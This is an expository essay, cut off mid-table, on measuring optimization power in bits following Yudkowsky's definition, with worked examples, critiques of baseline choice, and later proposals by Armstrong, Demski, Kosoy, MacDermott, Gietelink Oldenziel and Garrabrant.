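# Measuring optimization power by the smallness of the target hit

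## The idea of measuring optimization in bits

Optimization power measures how strongly something steers events towards results that rank high by a given standard. The optimizer may be a person, a firm, a computer program or natural selection, which has no mind. A stronger optimizer brings about results that would have been less likely without it. The measure therefore starts from the probability that a result at least as good would have come about with no optimizer at work, and expresses the smallness of that probability in bits, a unit of information.

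Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, proposed the idea in two blog posts in the autumn of 2008. He wanted a way to discuss AI systems that could help or harm humanity on a large scale without first settling whether a machine can be "really" intelligent. The main example in the earlier post, *Optimization* (2008), is a Toyota Corolla, which contains about 10²⁹ atoms. Nearly all arrangements of those atoms produce no vehicle, and most of the rest produce one that a driver would like less than the Corolla. The designers therefore hit a very small target in a very large space, and Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization by how small the target is.

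### The definition

To apply the definition, list the possible outcomes and rank them from worst to best. Find what share of them is at least as good as the outcome that occurred, counting that outcome itself. Then take the base-2 logarithm of the share and drop the minus sign. In symbols, for a result x:

optimization power of x = −log₂ P(a result at least as good as x)

Here P is the probability without the optimizer. A probability of one in a thousand gives about 10 bits, and one in a million gives about 20. Yudkowsky gave a fuller statement in *Measuring Optimization Power* (October 2008), where he justified the logarithm by the size of the improbabilities involved. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

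A case with eight possible states, all equally likely beforehand and no two equally good, shows the arithmetic.

| State reached | States at least as good | Share | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Second best | 2 | 2/8 | 2 |
| Third best | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| Fourth best | 4 | 4/8 | 1 |
| Worst | 8 | 8/8 | 0 |

The score is never below 0, and with eight equally likely states it can't exceed 3 bits, however capable the system is. A reader of Yudkowsky's second post gave an extreme example. An AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads can score only about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and builds a vast structure around the sun to make sure, because the score measures the result and not the effort.

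Counting states makes sense only when they are all equally likely by default. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later post that restates the definition, replaces the count with a default probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every outcome. This distribution, the baseline, describes what would happen without the optimization under study. Suppose the eight-state system, left alone, ends in one of its two best states once in a hundred times. Reaching the second-best state is then worth −log₂(0.01), or 6.64 bits, compared with 2 bits from simple counting. Much of the difficulty in using the measure is choosing the baseline and the set of outcomes it covers.

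The same calculation works for software. In a made-up example, a user asks a coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and revises code by itself) for a fast program to do a fixed job, and the agent returns one that works. For a baseline, an evaluator samples programs for the same request from the agent's base model, which is the language model before it was trained as an agent. The evaluator ranks them by speed, fastest first, and puts every program that fails at the bottom. One sample in 4,096 works and runs at least as fast as the agent's program, so the agent scores 12 bits, because 4,096 is 2¹².

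### Units, orderings and policies

Statisticians apply the same formula to the p-value, which is the probability, if some hypothesis and its background assumptions hold, of data at least as extreme as the data in hand. *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science* (Rafi and Greenland, 2020) explains the result with coin tosses: s bits are as surprising as s heads in a row from a fair coin. The agent's 12 bits thus correspond to twelve heads in a row. Because the scale is logarithmic, equal steps in probability can be very different steps in bits. In an example from *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (Rovetta, 2026), going from a probability of 0.04 to 0.01 adds 2 bits, while going from 0.94 to 0.91 adds about 0.05. An optimizer therefore gains far more bits by moving from the top 4 per cent of the baseline to the top 1 per cent than by moving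 from the top 94 per cent to the top 91 per cent.

Theoretical papers often use natural logarithms, which give the result in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the agent's 12 bits are about 8.3 nats. The choice between bits and nats matters no more than the choice between metres and feet. *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values* (Greenland and Rafi, 2020) makes this comparison for a similar pair of units.

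Yudkowsky's definition needs only a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better but doesn't measure how much better. If one base-model program in 4,096 is at least as good as the agent's, the score is 12 bits, whether the agent's program beats the typical one slightly or by a factor of fifty. A utility function measures how much better by assigning a number to each outcome. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so only comparisons between differences are meaningful. For example, the step from the third outcome to the second can be twice the step from the second to the first.

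A utility function is needed when results are uncertain. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines five states ranked A to E, with E the best. One action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to B and a 70 per cent chance of leading to D, while another has a 40 per cent chance of leading to A and a 60 per cent chance of leading to E. The ranking alone isn't enough to tell which action is better, because that depends on how much better E is than D and how much worse A is than B. Yudkowsky accepted this in the 2008 posts, where scoring a plan with uncertain consequences means knowing a utility function and finding the share of possible plans with at least as high an expected utility.

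A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for what a system does in each situation. The base model and the trained agent are two policies, since each assigns a probability to every program it might return for the same request. The basic definition scores a single result. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* extends it to an action by averaging the scores of the results the action may lead to. The same average works for a policy. If the agent returned a program scoring 12 bits on half its runs and one scoring 4 bits on the other half, its policy would score 8 bits.

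### Adding scores, and what no optimization scores

Scores for independent achievements add. Suppose a system reaches the second best of eight states in one task, scoring 2 bits, and the best of eight in an unrelated task, scoring 3. Without optimization, the chance of doing at least as well in both is 1/4 times 1/8, or 1/32, and −log₂(1/32) is 5. This is convenient, but a reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* observed that a machine that solves an eight-state puzzle has 3 bits after the first time and 6 after the second, though it has not become any stronger. The reader proposed treating the total as the amount of optimization exerted so far and rating the machine by its expected score on a single attempt, which is again an average over its policy.

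A system that does no optimizing still scores above zero on average. An example is a program drawn at random from the base model and scored against that same model. If the baseline is continuous, so that ties have no weight, the share of programs at least as fast as the one drawn is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Half of all such draws therefore score at least 1 bit, a quarter score at least 2, and one in 4,096 scores at least 12. The average is exactly 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits, as Greenland and Rafi note for the statistical version. With a small number of equally likely states, the average is a little lower, such as 1.09 bits for the eight states above.

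This hardly matters for a single score of 12 bits, but it matters a great deal for totals. Over a hundred unrelated tasks, the base model scored against itself would total about 144 bits. Greenland and Rafi had called their measure additive in early drafts and withdrew the word for this reason. Their correction applies to the example of 2 bits and 3 bits if both baselines are continuous. Two random draws have a 1 in 32 chance of doing at least that well on each task. But the chance that their scores sum to 5 bits or more, in any combination, is about 1 in 7, which corresponds to only 2.8 bits. An evaluator who reports a total over many tasks should therefore also report the total that the baseline would have scored.

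The statistician I. J. Good removed the surplus by subtracting 1 nat from each score. Greenland and Rafi don't, because small scores then become negative. That seems less of a drawback for an optimizer, since a negative score could mark a result worse than chance usually gives. Still, the uncorrected form is generally used.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines the zero differently. It treats "optimizing power" as a setting of the optimizer, a number k that is zero or more. At k = 0, which is no optimization by definition, every outcome keeps its baseline probability. As k grows, probability concentrates on the outcomes with the highest value. In the paper's main example, the optimizer multiplies each outcome's baseline probability by e raised to the power of k times the outcome's value, then rescales the probabilities so that they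 add up to one. However, k is not a number of bits and cannot be calculated from a single result, and in the example it changes with the unit of value.

So the terminology is not settled. Dovetail, the research group to which Cross and the other authors belong, gives yet another usage in its glossary. Dovetail's *Optimization* measures changes of state in "bits of optimization" and reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. Readers therefore need to check which of these quantities "optimization power" refers to in a given paper.

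### What a high score is evidence of

Yudkowsky also interpreted optimization power as the degree of surprise, in bits, at finding a result this good if no optimizer were present. This interpretation makes the measure part of Bayesian reasoning, in which people revise their beliefs according to how well each hypothesis predicted what they saw. Yudkowsky concluded that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimization processes that produce them.

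An early commenter on the post objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. Bayesian evidence is the probability of exactly this result if an optimizer is present, divided by its probability if none is. Optimization power gives the probability of this result or a better one without an optimizer, which is neither of those figures. In the commenter's example, everyone knows that any optimizer nearby would achieve at least 100 bits, and a 10-bit result turns up. Chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries, but the result is still evidence against an optimizer, because an optimizer would have done far better.

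The objection is correct, and it applies to the coding agent. Suppose someone finds the 12-bit program with no record of whether the agent or the base model wrote it. The 12 bits alone can't settle the question, because the answer also depends on what the agent usually returns. If the agent usually returns programs about that fast, the program is strong evidence that the agent wrote it. If the agent never returns anything below 30 bits, the program must have been a lucky draw from the base model.

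Even without such an oddity, a small tail probability changes the odds less than it appears to. Greenland and Rafi cite a bound from earlier statistical work. For a p-value p below 0.37, and with strong restrictions on the rival hypotheses, the odds against the tested hypothesis can rise by a factor of at most 1/(−e·p·ln p). At p = 0.05, the maximum factor is 2.46. At the agent's 1/4,096, it is about 181, which is substantial but far less than 4,096.

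Rafi and Greenland argue that their bits can count against a hypothesis but never in favour of another, because the calculation tests the hypothesis together with all its background assumptions. Similarly, a high optimization score may mean that an optimizer was at work or that somebody got the baseline wrong. Rovetta adds that a result that is very improbable under a model does not contradict it, since the model still allows that result. Whether to give up the model is a separate judgement that depends on other knowledge and on the consequences of being mistaken.

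Other readers have objected to making the measure depend on beliefs at all. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter complained that learning how an agent works would make its outputs less surprising and therefore, absurdly, less optimized. Another replied that the surprise is always relative to the assumption that no optimizer is present, which learning about the agent doesn't change. The reply seems right where the baseline is fixed. An evaluator who could predict the agent's program exactly would still find that one base-model draw in 4,096 matches it. The complaint keeps some force where the baseline is a matter of opinion, as it is for most events outside a computer.

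Much of this no longer applies when we already know an optimizer is present. We know the coding agent exists, so we only need the 12 bits to describe how rare its result would have been without the later training. They do that well enough as long as the evaluator has not picked the one run in thousands that happened to go well.

### From the definition to a number

Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate exact optimization powers for most real problems. He offered the definition as a standard for judging rougher methods. Even a rough estimate involves several decisions.

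The evaluator first chooses which outcomes to compare and what baseline to use. The coding agent's score would change if the evaluator compared programs by their text instead of their running time, or drew the baseline from human programmers. The evaluator then specifies the goal, which was easy when the user asked for speed but is much harder when nobody knows what a system is aiming at, or when the size of a gain matters as well as its rank. Together, these choices define the probability to estimate. If it is one in 4,096, the evaluator can draw programs and count how many meet the goal. If it is one in 2⁶⁰, no one can do this, and the evaluator needs either a cleverer estimate or a substitute, such as the distance between the trained model and its base model, or the amount of blind search that would match the result. Finally, the evaluator decides what the number may be used for. A score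 of twelve bits on one programming job applies to that job and that baseline, and inferring how capable or dangerous the agent is takes further argument.

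## Choosing what counts as an outcome and what would have happened anyway

People often explain a score of 20 bits by saying that it would take about a million random tries to do as well. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a post asking whether anyone had an agreed definition, Stuart Armstrong quoted this explanation and asked what counted as a random try. It could be a random string of characters, a draw from a weaker program, or a rerun of events without the optimizer, and each choice gives a different score for the same result.

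### How the choices change the score

Armstrong gave an example in a follow-up the next month, adapting a point by another reader. A machine has to print a non-negative whole number, and its goal is to make that number as small as possible. It prints 0. If the printer allows ten digits, only one of the 10¹⁰ possible numbers is this good, so the machine scores about 33 bits. If the printer allows twenty digits, it scores about 66 bits. The task is equally easy both times, and the score doubles only because the larger printer allows more numbers that are worse than 0.

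With some more invented figures, the coding agent's program, which scored 12 bits against its base model, can score almost anything.

| Outcomes compared | Baseline | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | Base model | 1 in 4,096 | 12 |
| Running time | Human engineers | 1 in 8 | 3 |
| Works or fails | Base model | 1 in 4 | 2 |
| Running time | Random characters | 1 in 2³⁰⁰ | 300 |

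The third row keeps the base model as the baseline and changes only the outcome space. If the evaluator records only whether a program works, the agent's program ties with every other working program, and a quarter of the base model's samples work. A coarse outcome space therefore limits how high any system can score. A finer one raises the limit only if the ranking uses the extra detail. Recording each program's text as well as its speed would leave the 12 bits unchanged, because equally fast programs would still tie and their probabilities would add to the same total.

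### Counting every possibility equally

The simplest baseline gives every outcome on the list the same probability. It requires no knowledge of how the world behaves, and two evaluators with the same list and ranking will calculate the same optimization power. It is also the correct baseline for shuffled cards or tossed coins, since nothing favours one arrangement over another.

In other cases, the number depends on how someone chose to list the outcomes. In a 2023 discussion of the measure, one commenter imagined a list containing "the laws of physics continue unbroken" followed by a huge number of ways of breaking them. Anything that ranks unbroken physics first would get a very high score on that list, even though the outcome was never in doubt. Using realistic probabilities as the baseline removes the problem, because outcomes that never happen add nothing to the total, however many are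 listed.

The 300 bits in the table have a similar defect, because random characters are also a uniform baseline. Almost no random text runs as a program. A typical working program from the base model might score 290 bits on this scale, so nearly all of the agent's 300 bits come from producing a program that works rather than from making it fast.

### The world without the system

Yudkowsky's bits measure how surprising an outcome would be without an optimizer, so a natural baseline is the same world without the system. This baseline also fits what people usually want to know, which is what difference the system made.

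Another participant in the 2023 discussion applied this to a robot that tidies a room. The room can end up tidy or untidy, and without the robot it would end up tidy once in 2,048 cases. The robot therefore scores 11 bits when it tidies the room.

The complaint that the measure depends on beliefs applies here too, because what would have happened without the robot exists only in people's minds. One critic compared this to a puzzle about entropy in physics. If entropy is our uncertainty about where the molecules are, then it seems that ice cubes melt because we become more uncertain about where their molecules are, which sounds wrong.

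Learning more about the room changes the score, although learning more about the robot does not. An observer who becomes surer that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot should give the robot more credit. But one reply was that people who dislike imaginary worlds can treat the baseline as a controlled experiment. They would set up a messy room, put the robot in and record what happens, then repeat this with the same room and no robot.

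This works well for rooms and computer programs, which people can set up again, but the experimenter must still decide what "the same room" includes. Suppose the room has an occupant who tidies it one day in seven. If the occupant stays for the trials without the robot, the robot's score drops to 2.8 bits. If the experimenter sends the occupant away, the score may be 11 bits. Both experiments are sound, but they measure the robot against different baselines. For events that nobody can repeat, such as the founding of a company, the baseline remains a matter of judgement, and well-informed people can disagree about it.

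Removing the system can also leave nothing to compare its result with. If nobody runs the coding agent, the user gets no program, so the probability of getting an equally fast one is zero and the agent's score is infinite. The evaluator therefore has to replace the agent with something else.

Armstrong's follow-up raised a more basic difficulty. Suppose a system reaches the second best of eight equally likely states. A full description of a state includes whether the system exists, so the state it reached, a world with the system, can't be one of the eight, which are worlds without it. To rank that state second among the eight, someone has to match worlds with the system to worlds without it. But the system may have changed much else, and some of the matching worlds are impossible because the system would have prevented them. Armstrong concluded that the measure needs some coarse-graining,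 a rule for treating different detailed states as the same.

For the robot, the rule is easy to find, since it only has to record whether the room is tidy. This is much harder when the system's own existence affects the ranking. If a system's goal includes its own survival, no world without it can be as good as one in which it succeeds, so its score would be infinite even if it were weak.

In *Meaning and Agency* (2023), Abram Demski argues that the baseline is a problem for an observer who already knows about the agent. In Yudkowsky's example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can predict the arrival but not the turns. Scoring the friend's driving requires a baseline in which the car turns at random, but the visitor expects the car to reach the airport whichever turns it takes. Measured against that expectation, arriving scores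 almost nothing. To get the random baseline, the visitor has to forget that the driver has a purpose while remembering the streets, the traffic and the car. Demski suspects that any general procedure for this would have to detect agents to know what to forget. The measure could then be used to check a suspected agent, but not to find agents in the first place.

A commenter replied that people do this all the time, for example when they judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would have done in the friend's place. Demski accepted that many cases are clear but doubted that a satisfying mathematical definition covers them all. The objection hardly affects the coding agent, because the evaluator knows which model to remove and can run the base model instead. It matters more for a government or an ecosystem, where it is unclear which parts to remove.

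Demski's alternative, called endorsement, leaves the observer's beliefs as they are. Alice sees Bob as optimizing for a goal if, after learning his choice, she would choose the same thing in pursuit of that goal. This test gives only a yes or a no, so Demski compares advisers to get degrees. If Alice would still follow Carol after hearing Bob's choice, but would not follow Bob after hearing Carol's, Carol ranks higher.

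A reader showed that these comparisons aren't always transitive. Two advisers guess the result of a hidden coin toss. Yves is wrong a quarter of the time and Zoe once in a hundred. A third adviser, Xenia, knows nothing about the coin but signals whenever Zoe is wrong. Alice should follow Yves whatever Xenia signals, and Zoe whatever Yves guesses. But she should not follow Zoe when Xenia signals, because Zoe is then wrong. Endorsement may help in recognizing agents, but it doesn't provide a scale for measuring them.

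### Bottle caps, livers and a Go master

Comparing the world with and without a system can also give high scores to things that are not optimizers. Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) gives the example of the cap on a water bottle, which is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep the water in. Without the cap, the water would probably spill or evaporate. If an open bottle stayed full one time in a thousand, the cap would score about 10 bits for keeping it full.

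Filan admits that Yudkowsky can answer the bottle cap example. Yudkowsky regards something as an optimizer only if describing it by its goals is simpler than describing how it works, and a bottle cap is easy to describe as a rigid object. So Filan adds a harder case, the liver, which works in a very complicated way. Without a liver, Filan would be dead and earning nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else a liver could do that would make its owner much richer. Compared with having no liver, then, Filan's liver counts as an excellent optimizer of Filan's bank balance.

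One reader proposed describing things like the bottle cap as "downstream from an optimizer". Filan objected that this definition would make the Earth's crust downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader made the more practical point that an ordinary cap keeps the water in only in a narrow range of circumstances, whereas a superintelligent cap would do so even if people tried hard to remove it. An evaluator can test for this by repeating the measurement in varied and hostile conditions. Filan's examples show that a high score doesn't prove that something has a purpose, although the 10 bits still fairly measure how much difference the cap makes to the water.

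The opposite error, scoring a skilful system too low, is also possible. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines being a fairly good Go player who is thinking hard about how to win. Unknown to the player, the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind, ready to take over if the player dies or starts making terrible moves. Removing the player would make the player's side more likely to win. If Shin would win 99 per cent of the time, the player's own victory scores about 0.01 bits. Any system with a good backup gets a similarly low score, however skilful it is.

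Alex Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) offers a baseline that doesn't require removing anything. Altair treats the world as a system that moves from state to state under fixed rules, and measures how many bits the system gains in the ranking over a run. Some systems move up the ranking by default, so Altair subtracts the average gain over all possible starting states or a sample of them. The difference is the run's "counterfactual optimization". Suppose lower positions rank higher, and a marble gains 6 bits by rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If marbles gain 6 bits on average from all the starting states, that marble's counterfactual optimization is zero. If someone lifts a marble out and drops it into a deeper hole, for a gain of 10 bits, that run scores 4.

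A commenter on Demski's post favoured a similar average. It includes runs that contain the optimizer, but they are too small a share to make much difference. The commenter accepted that somebody still has to decide how much weight each run gets. Altair was happy to measure bottle caps as optimizers, but a reader answered that a cap isn't one because it stops keeping the water in when its surroundings change. Altair tests for this separately by altering parts of the starting state and seeing how much of the gain remains.

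### A default action or a weaker system

Another possible baseline keeps the system in place but has it take some default action, such as doing nothing. The system then exists in both worlds being compared, which makes Armstrong's matching problem easier. This baseline is also easy to arrange with software, for instance by having a thermostat leave the heating off.

Doing nothing is not always a neutral baseline. A driver who does nothing on a motorway will crash, so even a poor driver who stays on the road scores well. The baseline also has to allow more than one outcome. If doing nothing always leads to the same outcome, any better outcome has a baseline probability of zero and therefore an infinite score, and every other outcome scores 0.

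The remaining option is to give the job to a weaker system, such as the base model or a typical person. This baseline is usually the easiest to sample, and it is informative for someone choosing between the two systems. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky suggested that people use it without noticing. They take a human level of intelligence for granted, so a solution that seems obvious to them doesn't impress them, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress, since programs were not yet matching the solutions that people found obvious.

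The score depends on the system chosen for comparison. If the engineers in the table improve until half of their programs are as fast as the agent's, the agent's score falls from 3 bits to 1, although its program is the same. Evaluators also can't add scores measured against different systems, because random typing and the base model produce different mixtures of fast and slow programs. The typical base-model program scored 290 bits against random characters, and the agent's scored 12 against the base model, but the agent's program scored 300 against random characters, not the sum of 302.

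### Equal difficulty, unequal scores

In another example from the 2023 discussion, a person has two buttons. One brings about the best world by that person's standards, and the other produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the first scores vastly more if we count possible worlds. The commenter considered using more realistic probabilities, since a taco is more likely to turn up in Berkeley than in a desert, but thought finding the right probabilities was "the entire problem".

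For the buttons, at least, it is reasonable to assume that the person would otherwise have pressed one of the two at random. The best world then had a probability of one half, so pressing its button scores 1 bit and pressing the other scores 0.

Tasks that differ greatly in difficulty can also get the same score, as a commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* pointed out. One task is to find the number that must be added to a given number to reach a given total. Another is to find values that make a complicated logical formula true. If each task has only one right answer, 100 binary digits long, a random guess has the same chance in both, and solving either one scores 100 bits. But the first is simple subtraction, while nobody knows a fast general method for the class of problems that includes the second. The commenter concluded that the odds of succeeding by luck are a poor measure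 of how sophisticated an algorithm is.

The measure was never meant to include effort. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that one mind can easily solve a problem that defeats another, so difficulty depends on who is searching. The score also reflects a system's circumstances. As Armstrong put it, an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. He didn't see this as a flaw, because he wanted to know how powerful a system is in practice. For the same reason, a score applies to a program together with its hardware and the time it has. An exhaustive search may succeed if it runs for ten years but fail if it runs for ten minutes.

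### Counting policies instead of outcomes

A reader of Armstrong's follow-up suggested ranking the system's possible outputs instead of the final states of the world, so that nobody would have to match one world to another. Yudkowsky had already suggested comparing a plan with other possible plans. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, has gone further and compared whole policies. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), in which Kosoy sets out a research programme, includes a version that draws rival policies from a prior, meaning a probability distribution fixed in advance. For a known goal, it amounts to this:

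optimization power of policy π = −log₂ P(a policy drawn from the prior has expected utility at least as high as π's)

The expected utility is the average utility a policy would achieve, given stated beliefs about its environment. In Kosoy's version, the prior gives more weight to policies that shorter computer programs can carry out, and each extra bit of program length halves the weight.

Counting policies instead of outcomes removes credit for luck. Suppose a lottery ticket wins one time in ten million. If we count outcomes and the baseline is buying one ticket, a winner scores about 23 bits. To count policies, suppose half the policies in the prior buy one ticket and half buy none. If tickets cost more than they return on average and utility is money, every policy does at least as well as buying a ticket, so buying one scores 0 bits whether or not it wins. Similarly, a coding agent that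 once returned a very fast program would be scored on its average result, not on that one run.

The king also loses his advantage, because every policy he is compared with starts with the same power. His score now depends only on how well he uses that power, which makes it a better measure of skill but a worse measure of influence.

Kosoy's prior also helps with the printer. A program that prints 0 is short whether the printer allows ten digits or twenty, so its weight, and therefore the score, stays about the same. If the prior gave equal weight to every number the printer might produce instead of favouring short programs, the scores would again be 33 and 66 bits.

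The prior also limits how high a policy can score. The share includes the policy being scored, so it can't be smaller than that policy's own weight. If the shortest program for a policy is 1,000 bits long, the policy can't score much more than 1,000 bits. The exact limit depends on the programming language, but switching between any two languages changes it by at most a fixed amount that is the same for every policy.

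The new measure requires a utility function, whereas the original needed only a ranking. It also requires somebody to decide what counts as an action. Many policies pick up a cup if the only actions are picking it up and leaving it, but hardly any do if an action is a setting for the force in every muscle. Kosoy raises a similar question about people, whose outputs could be the contractions of their muscles or the electrical states of their brain cells.

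Expected utility also depends on which beliefs are used to calculate it. A commenter on Filan's Go example imagines Alice, who has lived her whole life in a room with one button. She loves paintings and keeps pressing the button because people have given her every reason to believe that it creates beautiful ones, but it actually destroys them. Her policy is good given her beliefs but terrible for her goal given what the button really does. Similarly, the Go player doesn't know that terrible moves would bring in Shin and probably win the game. An evaluator has to either apply one set of beliefs to every agent or work out what each agent believes, which may be very hard.

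Nobody can calculate Kosoy's prior exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every policy. An evaluator would have to use a limited set of alternatives, such as other coding agents, and choosing the baseline would then mean choosing which agents to include.

### What to report

An evaluator who publishes a score in bits should state:

- which results the measurement distinguishes, how it ranks them, and how it treats ties and failures;
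- what took the system's place in the baseline, and what stayed the same;
- which conditions varied between trials, and how often each occurred;
- what time, tools and computing power the system and the baseline each had;
- whether the score compares outcomes or policies and, for policies, which alternatives and beliefs it uses;
- what the score would be under at least one other reasonable baseline.

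## Deciding whether the size of the gain counts

Optimization power ignores how much better one result is than another. For a single result, this only leaves out information. When results vary from run to run, averaging the bits can also rank two systems in the wrong order.

Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel gave a small example in an August 2023 follow-up to their *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Three outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4, are equally likely by default. One action always leads to the outcome with utility 3. Another leads to the outcome with utility 0 or the one with utility 4, with equal probability.

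| | Expected utility | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 |
| Even gamble between worst and best | 2 | 0.79 |
| Baseline | 2.33 | 0.72 |

Two of the three outcomes are at least as good as the middle one, so the middle one scores −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits. The best outcome scores 1.58 bits and the worst scores 0, so a gamble with equal chances of each averages 0.79 bits. The gamble scores higher than the middle outcome, although its expected utility is lower than both the middle outcome's and the baseline's.

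No other way of scoring ranks would help, because lowering the middle outcome's utility from 3 to 1 would make the gamble the better choice without changing the ranking.

### Utilities have no fixed zero or unit

Scoring outcomes by utility instead of rank would take the size of the gain into account, but a utility scale, like a temperature scale, has an arbitrary zero and unit. If a person's utilities for three outcomes are 0, 3 and 4, the 3 means that they would be equally happy with the middle outcome or with a gamble offering a three-quarters chance of the best and a one-quarter chance of the worst. Utilities of 0, 30 and 40 describe the same preferences, and so do 100, 103 and 104. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Frank Ramsey (1926), and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944), with the formal tools for building such scales.

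A score that changes when someone rewrites 4 as 40 therefore partly measures the notation. The same requirement applies well beyond this topic. For example, in *Characterizations of continuous adequate objective functions for ordinal or interval scaled data*, Bosi, Sbaiz and Zuanon (2026) accept a criterion for optimization only if changing the units of its inputs leaves the solutions unchanged.

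Alex Altair pointed out in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) that two systems can reach the same utility and beat the same share of alternatives, even though the results one missed were much better than those the other missed. Altair tentatively proposed measuring how fast expected utility rises relative to its current level. A system of constant power would then raise expected utility exponentially, which seemed natural for self-improving systems.

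The proportional gain depends on where the utility scale has its zero. In the example, securing the middle outcome raises expected utility from 2.33 to 3, a gain of 29 per cent. If we subtract 2 from every utility, the same change raises it from 0.33 to 1, a gain of 200 per cent. Altair suggested that having no resources might be a natural zero. A commenter disagreed, arguing that when people call a stubbed toe bad, they mean that it makes things worse than they would have been, which doesn't give the whole scale a zero.

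### Six requirements

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then wrote down the conditions a good measure should satisfy. Here p is the baseline, q is the distribution of outcomes with the system at work, and u is the utility function. E_q(u) is the expected utility under q, and OP(p, q, u) is the score.

| Requirement | In notation |
|---|---|
| Small changes in p, q or u change the score only slightly | OP is continuous |
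| The unit of utility doesn't matter | OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for α > 0 |
| The zero of utility doesn't matter | OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) |
| Unchanged expected utility scores 0 | OP(p, q, u) = 0 if E_q(u) = E_p(u) |
| Higher expected utility scores more | OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u) if E_q(u) > E_r(u) |
| The score of a mixture is the average of the scores (linearity) | OP(p, λq + (1−λ)r, u) = λOP(p, q, u) + (1−λ)OP(p, r, u) |

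Linearity lets an evaluator score individual outcomes and then average, as Yudkowsky's measure does.

The list needs an exception for utility functions that value every outcome equally. Multiplying a utility function by a small positive constant never changes the score, but it can bring the function as close as we like to one that is zero everywhere. That function must always score 0, so without the exception, continuity would force every score to be 0.

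Yudkowsky's measure doesn't depend on the zero or unit of utility and is linear, but it fails the other three requirements. In the example, the baseline scores 0.72 instead of 0, and the gamble outscores the better action. The measure also isn't continuous. Reaching the best outcome scores 1.58 bits whether the middle one has utility 3 or 3.99, but if the middle one reaches 4, the two tie and the score drops to 0.58.

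Not everyone accepts the two requirements about expected utility. One reader imagined someone who wants only to maximize income and can either take a menial job or get away with an armed robbery. The robbery pays less but seems to need more optimization. Another reader replied that we may want to credit only useful optimization, however hard the alternative is. They disagree about what the number is for, and someone who wants to know how hard a result was to bring about has little reason to accept the two requirements.

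### Why the six lead back to expected utility

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that any measure meeting all six is the expectation of a rescaled utility function. The proof is short.

Any distribution q is a mixture of certainties, so by linearity its score is the average of the scores for getting each outcome for certain. If f(x) is the score for getting outcome x for certain, then OP(p, q, u) = E_q(f), and f can't depend on the zero or unit of u.

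Because higher expected utility must score more, f has to rank every gamble the same way as u, so it can differ from u only in its zero and unit. In the example, the middle outcome is as good as a three-quarters chance of the best and a one-quarter chance of the worst, so f(middle) must equal ¾f(best) + ¼f(worst). The values of f for the best and worst outcomes therefore determine its value for the middle one, and the same argument works for any number of outcomes. This result is part of the theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Belavkin (2014), in *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*, gives a compact proof of their central theorem, using the fact that mixing two equally good gambles gives another equally good one.

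Finally, unchanged expected utility must score 0, which fixes the zero of f at the baseline. The result is

OP(p, q, u) = (E_q(u) − E_p(u)) / s

where s is a positive number that may depend on p and u and grows in proportion to the unit of utility. It could be the gap between the best and worst utilities, which is 4 in the example. The sure middle outcome then scores 0.17 and the gamble scores −0.08. It could also be the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, about 1.70, which gives 0.39 and −0.20.

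The theorem rules out a measure in bits that averages over outcomes and always agrees with expected utility, but it doesn't rule out an interesting choice of s. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had a seventh, informal requirement, that the measure be "interesting and not weird", and they took the theorem as moderately strong evidence that no measure meets all seven. They had hoped for something like Claude Shannon's measure of information, which helps people see things about probabilities that they would not easily see otherwise.

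The value of s matters only for comparisons between tasks. On a single task, the baseline and goal are the same for every system, so s is a single number, and dividing by it changes neither the order of the systems nor the ratios between their gains. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* doubted that a common scale across tasks was possible even in principle. Suppose one of two identical agents has an easy goal and the other has an impossible one. A requirement about zeros and units doesn't determine whether they should score the same because they are identical, or differently because only one of them succeeds.

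### Giving up linearity

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematics of agents, suggested a measure that meets the other five requirements but not linearity. It asks how little anyone would have had to disturb the baseline to do at least as well. KL divergence, the average over one distribution's samples of the logarithm of how much likelier it makes them than another does, measures the disturbance:

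OP(p, q, u) = the smallest D(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ with E_p′(u) ≥ E_q(u)

A system that changes a lot for a small gain gets credit only for the disturbance the gain required. If expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the least disturbance that would turn q into something as good as the baseline.

With only two outcomes, good and bad, the closest p′ is q itself. Suppose the good outcome has a baseline probability of one quarter. A system that raises this to three quarters scores ¼log₂(1/3) + ¾log₂(3), or 0.79 bits.

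| Chance of the good outcome | Average bits by rank | Garrabrant's measure, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (baseline) | 0.5 | 0 |
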